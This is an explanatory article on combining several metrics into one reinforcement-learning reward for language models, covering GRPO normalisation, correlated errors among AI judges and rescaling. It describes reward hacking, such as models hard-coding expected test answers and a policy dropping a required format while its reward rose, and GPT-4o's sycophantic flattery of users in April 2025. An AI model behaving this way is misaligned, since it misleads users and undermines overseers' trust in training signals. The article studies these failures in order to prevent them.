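# Combining several imperfect metrics into one reward, and testing whether the gains carry over to what was wanted

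## Why several metrics are combined, and what can go wrong

Developers of AI systems often train a model on a single number, the reward, which they compute from several measurements of the model's output. One measurement may record whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users liked it. None captures everything the developers want, but they hope the combination comes closer than any one measurement alone. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes two examples. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, was rewarded for correct answers and for the right format, while the Qwen2.5-Math models were rewarded for passing a right-or-wrong check and for the score a second, trained model gave them. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that production systems increasingly build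 written lists of criteria into training, though the labs often document this only in part.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged rash decisions. When one user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that it had potential.

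OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a reward that combined many signals: whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether they followed the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users liked them. The choice of signals and their weights shape the resulting model. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model handled memory and fresh data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

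Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that OpenAI's teams concluded they had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days before the post-mortem, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Both accounts are consistent with the post-mortem, but the post-mortem gives no weights and includes no training run with only the thumbs signal removed. OpenAI's diagnosis is plausible, but nobody outside the company has confirmed it with measurements.

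Before OpenAI released the update, its offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In A/B tests, the small number of users who received the new version preferred its responses and were more likely to come back the next day. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, and the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to validate the user and keep the conversation going. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, although its Model Spec discourages it. The company gave more weight to the evaluation and A/B results than to these concerns and released the update. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about a day.

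The A/B test had much the same weakness as the new reward signal. Both measured whether people liked the responses, so a model that learned to please would score well on both. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, counted that version among the overly sycophantic ones too.

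For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI added the missing measurement to the reward by scoring responses for sycophancy and training the model to lower the score. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the score on the offline sycophancy test fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests on real traffic, the share of sycophantic responses fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. The traffic figures are better evidence because they come from real conversations, but OpenAI did not state whether it produced them with the same scorer it used for the reward.

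A new signal can also affect behaviour in settings where its designers don't apply it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the growing use of goblins and gremlins in ChatGPT's metaphors to a reward meant for one optional personality, "Nerdy". That reward favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. The personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins. During training, though, the use of creature words grew by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions, where the reward did not apply.

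### From several scores to one number

The policy is the model in training, a rule that produces outputs for inputs. A metric is any procedure that scores an output, such as a formula, a test suite, a learned model, or a language model acting as judge. Researchers often reserve "metric" for evaluation and speak of "reward models" in training, but Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that the two do the same job and have the same faults, while the people who build them rarely cite each other. The intended property is what the trainers want more of, and no available metric measures it fully. The combiner is the function, with its weights and thresholds, that turns the metric scores into one combined score, which serves as the reward. In April 2025 OpenAI added a metric, which changed the combiner, and the combined score became a worse measure of the intended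 property.

Reinforcement learning connects these parts in a loop. The trainer gives the policy a prompt and samples several outputs. The metrics score each output, and the combiner reduces that output's scores to one number. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make outputs with high numbers more likely and those with low numbers less likely, and the loop repeats with the next prompt.

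The need for one number comes from the mathematics of the adjustment. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ gives output $y$ to prompt $x$, and $R(x,y)$ for the reward. Training tries to raise the average reward $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]$, and the direction of steepest increase, the policy gradient, is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

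The second factor is a direction in which a small step makes output $y$ more likely. The reward sets the length of the step and, if negative, reverses it. Two separate scores for each output would give two gradients, $\nabla J_1$ and $\nabla J_2$, which may well point in different directions, but each update can move the parameters in only one. The mixed gradient $w_1\nabla J_1 + w_2\nabla J_2$ is the gradient of $w_1J_1 + w_2J_2$, so anyone who mixes the gradients has chosen a weighted sum, perhaps without writing it down.

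In a common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the size of the push depends on how an output compares with others for the same prompt. In the form that *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese language model, sets out, output $i$ in a group of $G$ receives the push

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{s},$$

where $R_i$ is the output's own reward, $\mu$ the average reward in the group and $s$ the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

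Adding a second metric can weaken the first, even when the first is unchanged. In an invented example, four answers to one prompt each receive a score from a primary metric and a score for user approval. The combiner first uses the primary metric alone, then gives it a weight of 0.6 and approval a weight of 0.4.

| Answer | Primary | Approval | Push, primary alone | Combined score | Push, combined |
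|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank and correct | 0.9 | 0.3 | +1.60 | 0.66 | +0.65 |
| Flattering, mostly correct | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.72 | +1.29 |
| Vague | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.53 | 0.50 | −1.08 |
| Flattering and wrong | 0.4 | 0.7 | −1.07 | 0.52 | −0.86 |

The primary metric still has the larger weight, and it still ranks the frank answer first. The training algorithm nevertheless pushes hardest towards the flattering one. The order of the top two flips as soon as the primary weight drops below two thirds. (Nominal weights are only part of the story, since a metric whose scores vary more also pulls harder.)

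### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

Reward hacking occurs when training raises the reward without improving the intended property, or while harming it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists some standard cases: an agent in a racing game that circles to collect points and never finishes the race, and language models that pass unit tests by hard-coding the expected answers.

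In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) let $r^\star(x,y)$ be the true objective, which nobody observes, and $\tilde r(x,y)$ the reward used in its place. The reward is misspecified if it ranks outputs in a different order from $r^\star$. Under the strict definition, which they take from Joar Skalse and colleagues, hacking occurs when optimising $\tilde r$ lowers the expected value of $r^\star$. Everyday usage also covers cases where the true objective does not change. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), an experiment on legal reasoning, the reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while a measure of correctness stayed near zero.

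The general principle behind this is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's division of the law into four variants. In the regressional variant, picking the outputs with the highest scores also favors those whose scores were raised by measurement error. In the extremal variant, a relation between metric and quality that holds for ordinary outputs breaks down for unusual ones. In the causal variant, the metric accompanies quality without producing it, so raising the metric doesn't improve quality. The adversarial variant requires an agent that exploits the metric for its own ends.

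The same work cites a proof that an agent optimising a limited set of signals must neglect the qualities those signals omit, which is the basic argument for adding metrics. Adding metrics doesn't help, however, if they all omit the same quality. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a reward with four terms: length up to 50 words, the share of distinct words, a bonus of 0.3 for any punctuation mark that ends a sentence, and a penalty of 0.3 for answers under five words. All four measure only the surface of the text, so changing a dose from 50 mg to 500 mg leaves them unchanged unless the new figure already appears elsewhere in the answer. The designers knew this and relied on earlier training for the facts.

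### Repeated measures and different properties

Developers combine metrics in two quite different situations, and since both usually end in a weighted sum, it is easy to confuse them.

Sometimes the metrics are repeated measures of the same property, and the purpose of combining them is to cancel their errors. Suppose an answer has a true overall quality of 7 out of 10 and five judges give it 6, 8, 7.5, 6.5 and 7.5. Their mean is 7.1, closer to the truth than any single judge's score. If the judges' errors are independent, each with variance $\sigma^2$, the mean of $K$ judges has error variance $\sigma^2/K$. Averaging cannot cancel an error that all the judges share. If all five add a point for length, the mean becomes 8.1, and adding fifty more judges with the same bias would not remove the extra point.

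Shared error of this kind looks common among AI judges. Gehrmann asked language models whether summaries were attributable to their source articles, a yes-or-no question that human raters had already answered. Two reasoning models gave the same verdict 89% of the time, whereas human raters agreed with each other 73% of the time. No AI judge in the test matched the human labels more than about 74% of the time. Two judges with 74% accuracy that agree with each other 89% of the time must both differ from the labels on at least a fifth of the summaries. If their errors were independent, both would differ from the labels on only about 7%. Some of this is surely noise in the labels, since the human raters often disagreed. Still, a second AI judge adds much less information than a count of judges would suggest.

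In the other situation, the metrics measure different properties, such as accuracy, length and safety. They are not estimates of the same true value, so averaging them does not cancel out their errors. Instead, the weights set how much of one property the trainers will give up for more of another. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reports that a penalty on long reasoning shortened the model's reasoning, but accuracy on the test benchmark fell from 24.6 to 20.91.

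Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, measured such a trade-off. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to write long factual answers, varying only the reward. Grounding is the share of answers with no unsupported sentences. Coverage reflects how many points from a question-specific checklist an answer includes.

| Reward | Grounding | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.214 | 0.459 |
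| Grounding only | 0.412 | 0.334 |
| Coverage only | 0.097 | 0.546 |
| Weighted sum | 0.273 | 0.499 |

When the reward measured only grounding, the model learned to say less, because making fewer claims reduced the chance of making an unsupported one. When the reward measured only coverage, the model wrote more and supported less of it. The weighted sum of grounding (0.5), coverage (0.4) and a general relevance judgement (0.1) was the only one of these rewards to improve both grounding and coverage, but its grounding gain was about 70% smaller than that of the grounding-only reward. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the use. A publisher of drug information might prefer the terser model, and further measurement of these answers could not show that preference to be wrong. The researchers also combined measurements purely to reduce error, by averaging two AI judges' verdicts on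 the same question during the evaluation.

Developers can go wrong by confusing metrics that measure different properties with metrics that are noisy measures of the same quality. If they treat different properties as one quality, they may drop the metric that differs from the rest, which could be the safety metric. The opposite mistake can give one quality too much weight. For example, a developer who treats five quality judges as five separate properties and adds one safety metric, all with equal weight, unintentionally gives quality five sixths of the total.

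Real systems combine metrics both to cover different properties and to measure the same property more reliably. GLM-5's general-purpose training targets basic correctness, emotional intelligence and task-specific quality, and scores them with a blend of three kinds of metric that have different weaknesses. Fixed rules are precise but narrow, reward models that output only a score are steady but easier to hack, and language models that write out an evaluation are harder to hack but noisier. A single metric can also reflect more than one property. As OpenAI pointed out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong with an answer, so it is partly another noisy measure of quality. But it also reflects whether the answer told users what they hoped to hear, which is a different property and one that OpenAI did not want to increase.

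### The order of the work

A developer who wants to combine metrics therefore starts by checking what each one measures and which errors they share. The developer then puts the metrics on one scale, so that the weights reflect how much each metric actually affects the combined score. Next, they choose a combination rule, such as the familiar weighted sum, and then the weights, which they can set by hand, fit to data, find by evolutionary search or learn by gradient. They then decide how far to optimize the policy for the combined score. Finally, they measure the intended property independently of the reward and, if it has not improved along with the combined score, find out which earlier step caused the problem.

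## Checking the metrics before combining them

### Agreement among answers to the same prompt

Developers often validate a metric by collecting human ratings for many answers to many prompts and computing a single correlation. That correlation can be misleading for training because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. Anything that raises or lowers every score for one prompt equally cancels out, so only the differences between answers to the same prompt affect the policy. In this invented example, a person and an AI judge each rate two answers to each of three prompts.

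| Prompt | Answer | Human | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 9 | 8 |
| Easy | B | 8 | 9 |
| Medium | A | 6 | 5 |
| Medium | B | 5 | 6 |
| Hard | A | 3 | 2 |
| Hard | B | 2 | 3 |

The correlation across all six answers is 0.92 because the human and the judge both give high scores on the easy prompt and low scores on the hard one. But on every prompt, the judge scores the worse answer higher. If we subtract each rater's average for each prompt before correlating the scores, we get the within-prompt correlation, which is −1. Training on this judge would push the policy the wrong way on all three prompts.

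Real judges show a less extreme version of this gap. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The scores correlated with reference ratings at 0.47 overall but at 0.27 within prompts. About three quarters of the variance in the judge's scores was between prompts, which doesn't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt. Picking the answer the judge scored highest achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect picking would have achieved.

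Ties made the problem worse. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and two thirds of the pairs tied. In GRPO, tied answers get the same training signal. When Landesberg instead asked the judge which of two answers was better, the share of the possible improvement achieved on the same pairs rose from 21% to 61%. The benefit didn't carry over to a stricter comparison of four answers that accounted for the extra judging.

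Landesberg also found that adding deliberately bad answers to the test set raised the overall correlation to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling similar answers apart. In a smaller comparison, all five judges had a higher correlation overall than within prompts, from GPT-5.2 (0.87 against 0.70) down to Llama-3.3-70B (0.31 against 0.23). Landesberg trained no models, and the reference ratings were stand-ins for quality. Still, because GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, a developer should sample several answers per prompt from the policy itself, have people compare them, and record the within-prompt correlation and tie rate for each metric.

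### Which errors matter in training

Even within a prompt, some mistakes cost far more than others. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out which ones by following how policy gradient moves probability between answers. In their simplest case, each answer $y$ has its own adjustable number, the logit $z_y$, from which the policy computes the answer's probability $\pi(y)$. If $r(y)$ is the reward and $V$ the policy's current average reward, the logit changes at the rate

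$$\frac{dz_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big).$$

An answer's logit therefore rises only if its reward beats the average, and it rises faster if the answer is already common.

Two kinds of metric error are mostly harmless. If a metric gives a poor answer the wrong score, but the score is still below the policy's starting average, the policy moves away from that answer anyway. Errors also have little effect on training if the policy almost never gives the affected answers at the start. How rare those answers must be depends on the length of training. The maximum starting probability for which the guarantee holds shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so a rare exploit can still become common in a long run.

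The familiar harmful error is a high reward for a bad answer, which leads to reward hacking. Shang and colleagues add a less obvious one, a middling reward for a bad answer that the policy gives often. This can slow training even when the reward is too low for the policy to settle on that answer.

An error in a metric can even help the policy learn. In one of the paper's experiments, one excellent answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and many bad ones have −1. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that the policy starts with 1% on the excellent answer, 20% on the mediocre one and 79% on the bad ones. The average reward is −0.62. The excellent answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62 ≈ 0.016, and the mediocre answer's at 0.20 × 1.42 ≈ 0.28, about 18 times as fast. The policy concentrates on the mediocre answer and can stay there for a long time. If the metric instead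 wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, the average falls to −0.98, the mediocre answer's logit starts to shrink, and the policy moves directly toward the excellent answer. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the excellent answer is rare enough at the start.

The proofs assume a single prompt, a very simple policy and exact gradients, so the group also tested the idea by training four small language models with each of 13 reward models, with another reward model standing in for the true reward. Reward models are usually tested on ranking accuracy, the share of examples in which they score the preferred answer highest. The group's version doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error when every rejected answer scores below the policy's average. This version usually predicted better than the standard one which reward model would train the policy best, but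 the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Ranking accuracy on a public benchmark, RewardBench 2, was a much worse predictor than accuracy on the training prompts. High ranking accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a metric will train a policy well.

In another experiment, they trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two formal constraints at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint, and the other gave a point only for satisfying both. When the model already satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, the half-point reward could lead it to learn only the easy one. With other pairs of constraints, the half-point reward worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed. A weighted sum of metrics also gives partial credit, so it is worth measuring how often the starting policy already does well on each metric and on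 all of them together.

### Qualities that no metric covers

A set of individually good metrics may still leave something out. Developers can check by listing the qualities that make up the intended property, then taking some good answers and damaging one quality at a time. If no metric's score falls, nothing in the set measures that quality. For example, changing the dose in a medical explanation would not lower the reward described earlier. The list will miss qualities that nobody thought of, so developers should also ask people to judge the answers overall, then read the ones where those judgements differ most from the metrics.

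Naming a quality in a judge's instructions doesn't ensure that the judge measures it separately. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) asked 14 language models to rate answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. They then counted the independent directions needed to account for 95% of the variation in the four scores. Human ratings required all four, but three or fewer were enough for 11 of the 14 models, so at least one of those models' four scores added almost nothing to the others.

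Where a gap does appear, an older specialised metric may fill it better than another general-purpose judge. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with only 550 million parameters, on a set of hard comparisons. For translations from English into Chinese, CometKiwi chose the better translation 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, but GPT-4o did better on translations into English.

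### How shared errors limit averaging

Averaging several judges of the same quality divides the error variance by their number only if their errors are independent. To see what happens when they are not, suppose that each of $J$ judges has an error $e_j$ with variance $\sigma^2$ and that the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\rho$. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. With $J$ judges there are $J$ variances, each equal to $\sigma^2$, and $J(J-1)$ covariances, which average $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $J^2$ gives the variance of the mean error $\bar e$:

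$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{(J-1)\rho}{J}\right).$$

The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose mean would have the same error variance. Setting the expression equal to $\sigma^2/J_{\text{eff}}$ gives

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}.$$

The formula comes from survey sampling, where Leslie Kish used it in the 1960s for respondents who resemble one another.

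| Judges | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 4.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| No limit | No limit | 5 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

Five judges whose errors correlate at 0.6 count as about 1.5 independent judges, and fifty count as only 1.6. If the correlation is $\rho$, the effective number never exceeds $1/\rho$, however many judges a developer adds. Five judges whose errors correlate at 0.2 count as 2.8, more than fifty judges with a correlation of 0.6.

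### Why disagreement cannot reveal a shared error

It would be convenient to estimate $\rho$ from the judges' scores alone, for instance by treating close agreement as a sign of accuracy. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that this cannot work without further assumptions. Split each judge's error into a part $c$ that all the judges share and a part $u_j$ of its own, with all these parts independent. Measure disagreement, $D$, as the average squared distance of the judges' scores from their mean. Then

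$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

The shared part appears in the first formula, where averaging does not reduce it, but not in the second. The amount of disagreement among judges therefore doesn't determine how accurate their mean is, and judges who agree closely can all be badly wrong.

The proof takes one line. Judge $j$'s score is the true quality $q$ plus the error $e_j$. Pick any quantity $h$ that varies from answer to answer, add it to the true quality and subtract it from every judge's error. The scores are unchanged, since $(q+h) + (e_j-h) = q + e_j$. Suppose five judges all give a long answer about 8 out of 10. Perhaps the answer deserves an 8, or perhaps it deserves a 6 and every judge adds two points for length. No calculation on the judges' scores can tell these cases apart. (A shared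 error that is the same for every answer to a prompt does no harm in GRPO, because it cancels. A bonus for length does not cancel, because the answers differ in length.)

The developer therefore needs a measure of quality from outside the panel, such as human ratings or an exact check of the answer. Afrin and Shihab call it an anchor. But an anchor has its own errors, and a single noisy one makes the judges look worse than they are. If the anchor's score is $q + \eta$, where $\eta$ is its error, then subtracting it from a judge's score leaves $e_j - \eta$, so every judge's estimated error contains the same $\eta$. If $\eta$ is independent of the judges' errors and has variance $\tau^2$, it adds $\tau^2$ to every variance and covariance, as a real shared error would.

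A second anchor solves this if its error is independent of the first anchor's and of the judges'. We can estimate the judges' errors once with each anchor, then take the covariance between the two sets of estimates. Because the noise terms $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are uncorrelated with each other and with $e_j$, only the covariance of the judges' own errors remains. In a simulation of four judges whose errors had a correlation of 0.5, the true variance of the mean error was 0.625. One anchor with a noise variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, and two such anchors gave 0.623.

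Finding two such anchors is much harder in practice. Afrin and Shihab tested two reward models from different families as anchors, using eight answers per prompt from a small language model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the anchors' scores correlated at 0.42, and each anchor ranked a correct answer first on about 70% of the problems for which the language model had produced one. On open-ended prompts, their scores correlated at −0.21, so at least one anchor measured quality poorly there. For programming, Afrin and Shihab hoped to use unit tests as an exact anchor, but the language model passed none of the test suites, leaving nothing to compare.

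GSM8K was the only real task with a usable exact check, but its sample was too small. With 80 pairs of answers, the margin added for sampling error was about 0.61, while the typical estimated variance was 0.017. The researchers calculate they would need roughly 100,000 pairs. Their correction has so far worked only on simulated data.

They also estimated the effective number of judges on real models. Four reward models from three families counted as about 1.5 on answers from each of two small generators. Because they measured the errors against a single outside reward model, that model's own noise probably made the errors look more shared than they were. (Averaging still helped a little. In a separate test on GSM8K, the mean of five judges picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did.)

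Human ratings cause the same problem when there are few of them per answer. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) took data with 100 human labels per item and repeated their calculation using fewer. On one dataset, a measure of how diverse the judges' errors were, expressed as a number of independent human labellers, fell from 4.2 with all 100 labels to 3.4 with five, even though the judges' answers were the same.

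### How correlated the errors of current judges are

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gives the most direct measurements of how often judges share errors. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority of 100 human labels was taken as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9% of the time. On this dataset and two similar ones, differences in difficulty between items explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall from independent voting.

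Mixing developers did not help much. The three most correlated pairs all came from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 0.60. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46. On two of the three datasets the best single judge beat the panel clearly, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%, and on the third they were level. (A developer would need human labels to know which judge is best.)

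These are classification tasks with one judgement per item, which differs from scoring several answers to a prompt. Kohli's check on RewardBench is closer to training, since the judges choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. On that benchmark, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.0 independent judges.

A larger panel did no better. Li and colleagues ran 32 models on the same three language datasets and found between 2.0 and 2.2 effective votes. The count depends on the purpose. When the aim was to reproduce how people's opinions split on each item, rather than just the majority answer, the same panels were equivalent to between 2.3 and 3.8 people.

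Models' ratings seem to match people's less well on subjective qualities than on checkable ones. Mukherjee and colleagues had five models and three people rate answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. On whether the language was acceptable, scores correlated at 0.36 both between two models and between two people, but at only 0.21 between a model and a person. On whether the answer met the task's stated requirements, the correlation between a model and a person was 0.42, close to the 0.47 between two people. On the subjective qualities, averaging more models' scores brought the result closer to the models' common view but not to the human one. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) describes a similar pattern in predicting the results of real A/B tests, where two judges agreed with each other three to four times as strongly as either agreed with the outcomes.

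Using stronger models may not fix this. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance, and more accurate models had more similar errors. When 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, their errors correlated at about 0.65. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth at most about 1.5 independent judges. Noise in the hand labels inflates the correlation, for the reason Afrin and Shihab give.

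Asking the same model repeatedly helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), one small judge's accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five.

Some results favour panels of judges. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, cites a study in which pooling three models raised agreement with expert marks by up to 0.15 over the best single model, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that panels reduced bias in rating sentiment and toxicity, and that adding more than three judges helped little. Panels that also varied the prompt and the rating scale did better than panels that varied only the model. Kohli found no benefit from rewording the prompt, but that experiment gave all nine judges the same new wording, so it did not test a panel with varied prompts. Averaging probably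 helps most when judges differ in severity or apply a fine scale inconsistently, and least when they all accept the same convincing wrong answer.

A developer with a few hundred human labels can do better than picking the most accurate judges. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 models and replaced at most two. In all eight cases they tried, they found a panel that was 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate and whose errors were 25% to 56% more diverse by their measure. The models they removed ranked among the top six for accuracy, and the ones they added ranked 15th or lower.

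## Putting the metrics on one scale

### Weight times spread

Suppose a developer adds a helpfulness score and a safety score with equal weights. Among answers to the same prompt, the helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, the safety scores have one of 0.3, and the two are uncorrelated. The variance of the sum is then 1.5² + 0.3² = 2.25 + 0.09 = 2.34, and helpfulness accounts for about 96% of it despite the equal weights. Safety decides which of two answers ranks higher only when their helpfulness scores are nearly equal.

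The influence of metric $k$ on the combined reward depends on its effective weight, $w_k\sigma_k$, which is its weight times its standard deviation. Here the effective weights are 1.5 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, so safety would need five times the weight of helpfulness to have equal influence. *MO-GRPO* (2025) identifies this bias towards high-variance metrics as a weakness of GRPO that makes reward hacking more likely.

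Only the spread among answers to the same prompt matters, because GRPO cancels differences between prompts. For the GPT-5 judge that Landesberg tested, about three quarters of the variance lay between prompts, so the standard deviation within a prompt was about half the overall standard deviation (√0.25 = 0.5). Dividing that judge's scores by their overall standard deviation would give the judge about half the intended influence.

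Correlated metrics reinforce one another in a weighted sum even when their spreads are equal. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) gives the covariance of the sum with metric $k$ as $w_k + \sum_{j\neq k} w_j\rho_{jk}$ when every metric has a standard deviation of 1, where $w_j$ is the weight on metric $j$ and $\rho_{jk}$ is its correlation with metric $k$. With two quality judges that correlate at 0.8, an uncorrelated safety score and weights of 1, the covariance is 1.8 for each judge and 1 for safety.

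Whitening is meant to remove the overlap between metrics by transforming them so that they are uncorrelated before they are added. However, it can turn a small weight negative. With weights of 1.0 and 0.3, the smaller one becomes negative once the correlation passes 0.55. In training runs on school mathematics, the model learned to leave out the required answer format, and its format score fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising. Merging near-duplicate metrics into one is safer than whitening them.

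### Four ways to rescale a metric

In this invented example, a judge gives each of four answers to one prompt a score out of 10. On an earlier calibration set, its scores had a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2.

| Answer | Judge's score | Fixed range | Calibration z-score | Rank | Group z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.0 | 0.90 | +1.50 | +1.00 | +0.53 |
| B | 8.9 | 0.89 | +1.45 | +0.33 | +0.50 |
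| C | 8.8 | 0.88 | +1.40 | −0.33 | +0.47 |
| D | 3.0 | 0.30 | −1.50 | −1.00 | −1.50 |

The simplest method subtracts each metric's lowest possible score and divides by its range. A score of 0.9 then means the same thing throughout training, which helps if the combiner has thresholds. But metrics with the same range can still vary by different amounts. In Olaleye and colleagues' tool-calling experiments, the format reward was 0 or 1, while the length reward for answers that earned it varied only between 0.61 and about 0.76.

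A z-score subtracts the calibration mean and divides by the calibration standard deviation. If the calibration set has several answers per prompt from the starting policy, the developer can divide by the within-prompt spread instead. These figures go out of date as the policy changes. Once nearly every answer satisfies a metric, its scores vary less and its effective weight shrinks, though a developer may be happy for a metric to count less once the policy reliably satisfies it.

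Converting scores to ranks discards the size of the gaps between them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method called GOPO that uses only the order of a reward model's scores. Reward models learn from comparisons between two answers, so the same 0.6-point gap may reflect a real difference for some answers and nothing for others. The drawback of using ranks is visible in the table, where answers A and C differ by 0.2 points, which could be noise, but their ranks are twice as far apart as those of C and D, which differ by 5.8 points.

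Group normalisation also produces z-scores, but it takes the mean and standard deviation from the answers sampled for the current prompt. It needs no calibration set and adapts as the policy changes. However, four answers give only a rough estimate of the spread. Because that estimate differs from prompt to prompt, the gain in one metric needed to offset a given loss in another differs too.

### How GRPO loses information, and GDPO's repair

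GRPO adds the metrics together before normalising within the group. The push described earlier, called the advantage, is an answer's weighted total minus the group's mean total, divided by the standard deviation of the group's totals. Dividing by the same number for every answer does not change their order, so the metric with the largest effective weight still dominates the ranking. The division only changes the size of this prompt's advantages relative to those of other prompts.

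In the Nvidia paper *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) showed that dividing by the standard deviation erases differences that ought to matter. With two yes-or-no rewards and two answers, totals of 0 and 1 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. Totals of 0 and 2 have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.41, which gives the same advantages. An answer that earns both rewards is therefore reinforced no more strongly than an answer that earns one.

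Their repair, group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO), normalises each reward separately within the group, adds the results, and then normalises over the whole training batch:

$$A_{k,i} = \frac{r_{k,i} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}, \qquad A_i = \sum_k w_k A_{k,i}, \qquad \hat A_i = \frac{A_i - \mathrm{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{batch}}(A) + \epsilon}.$$

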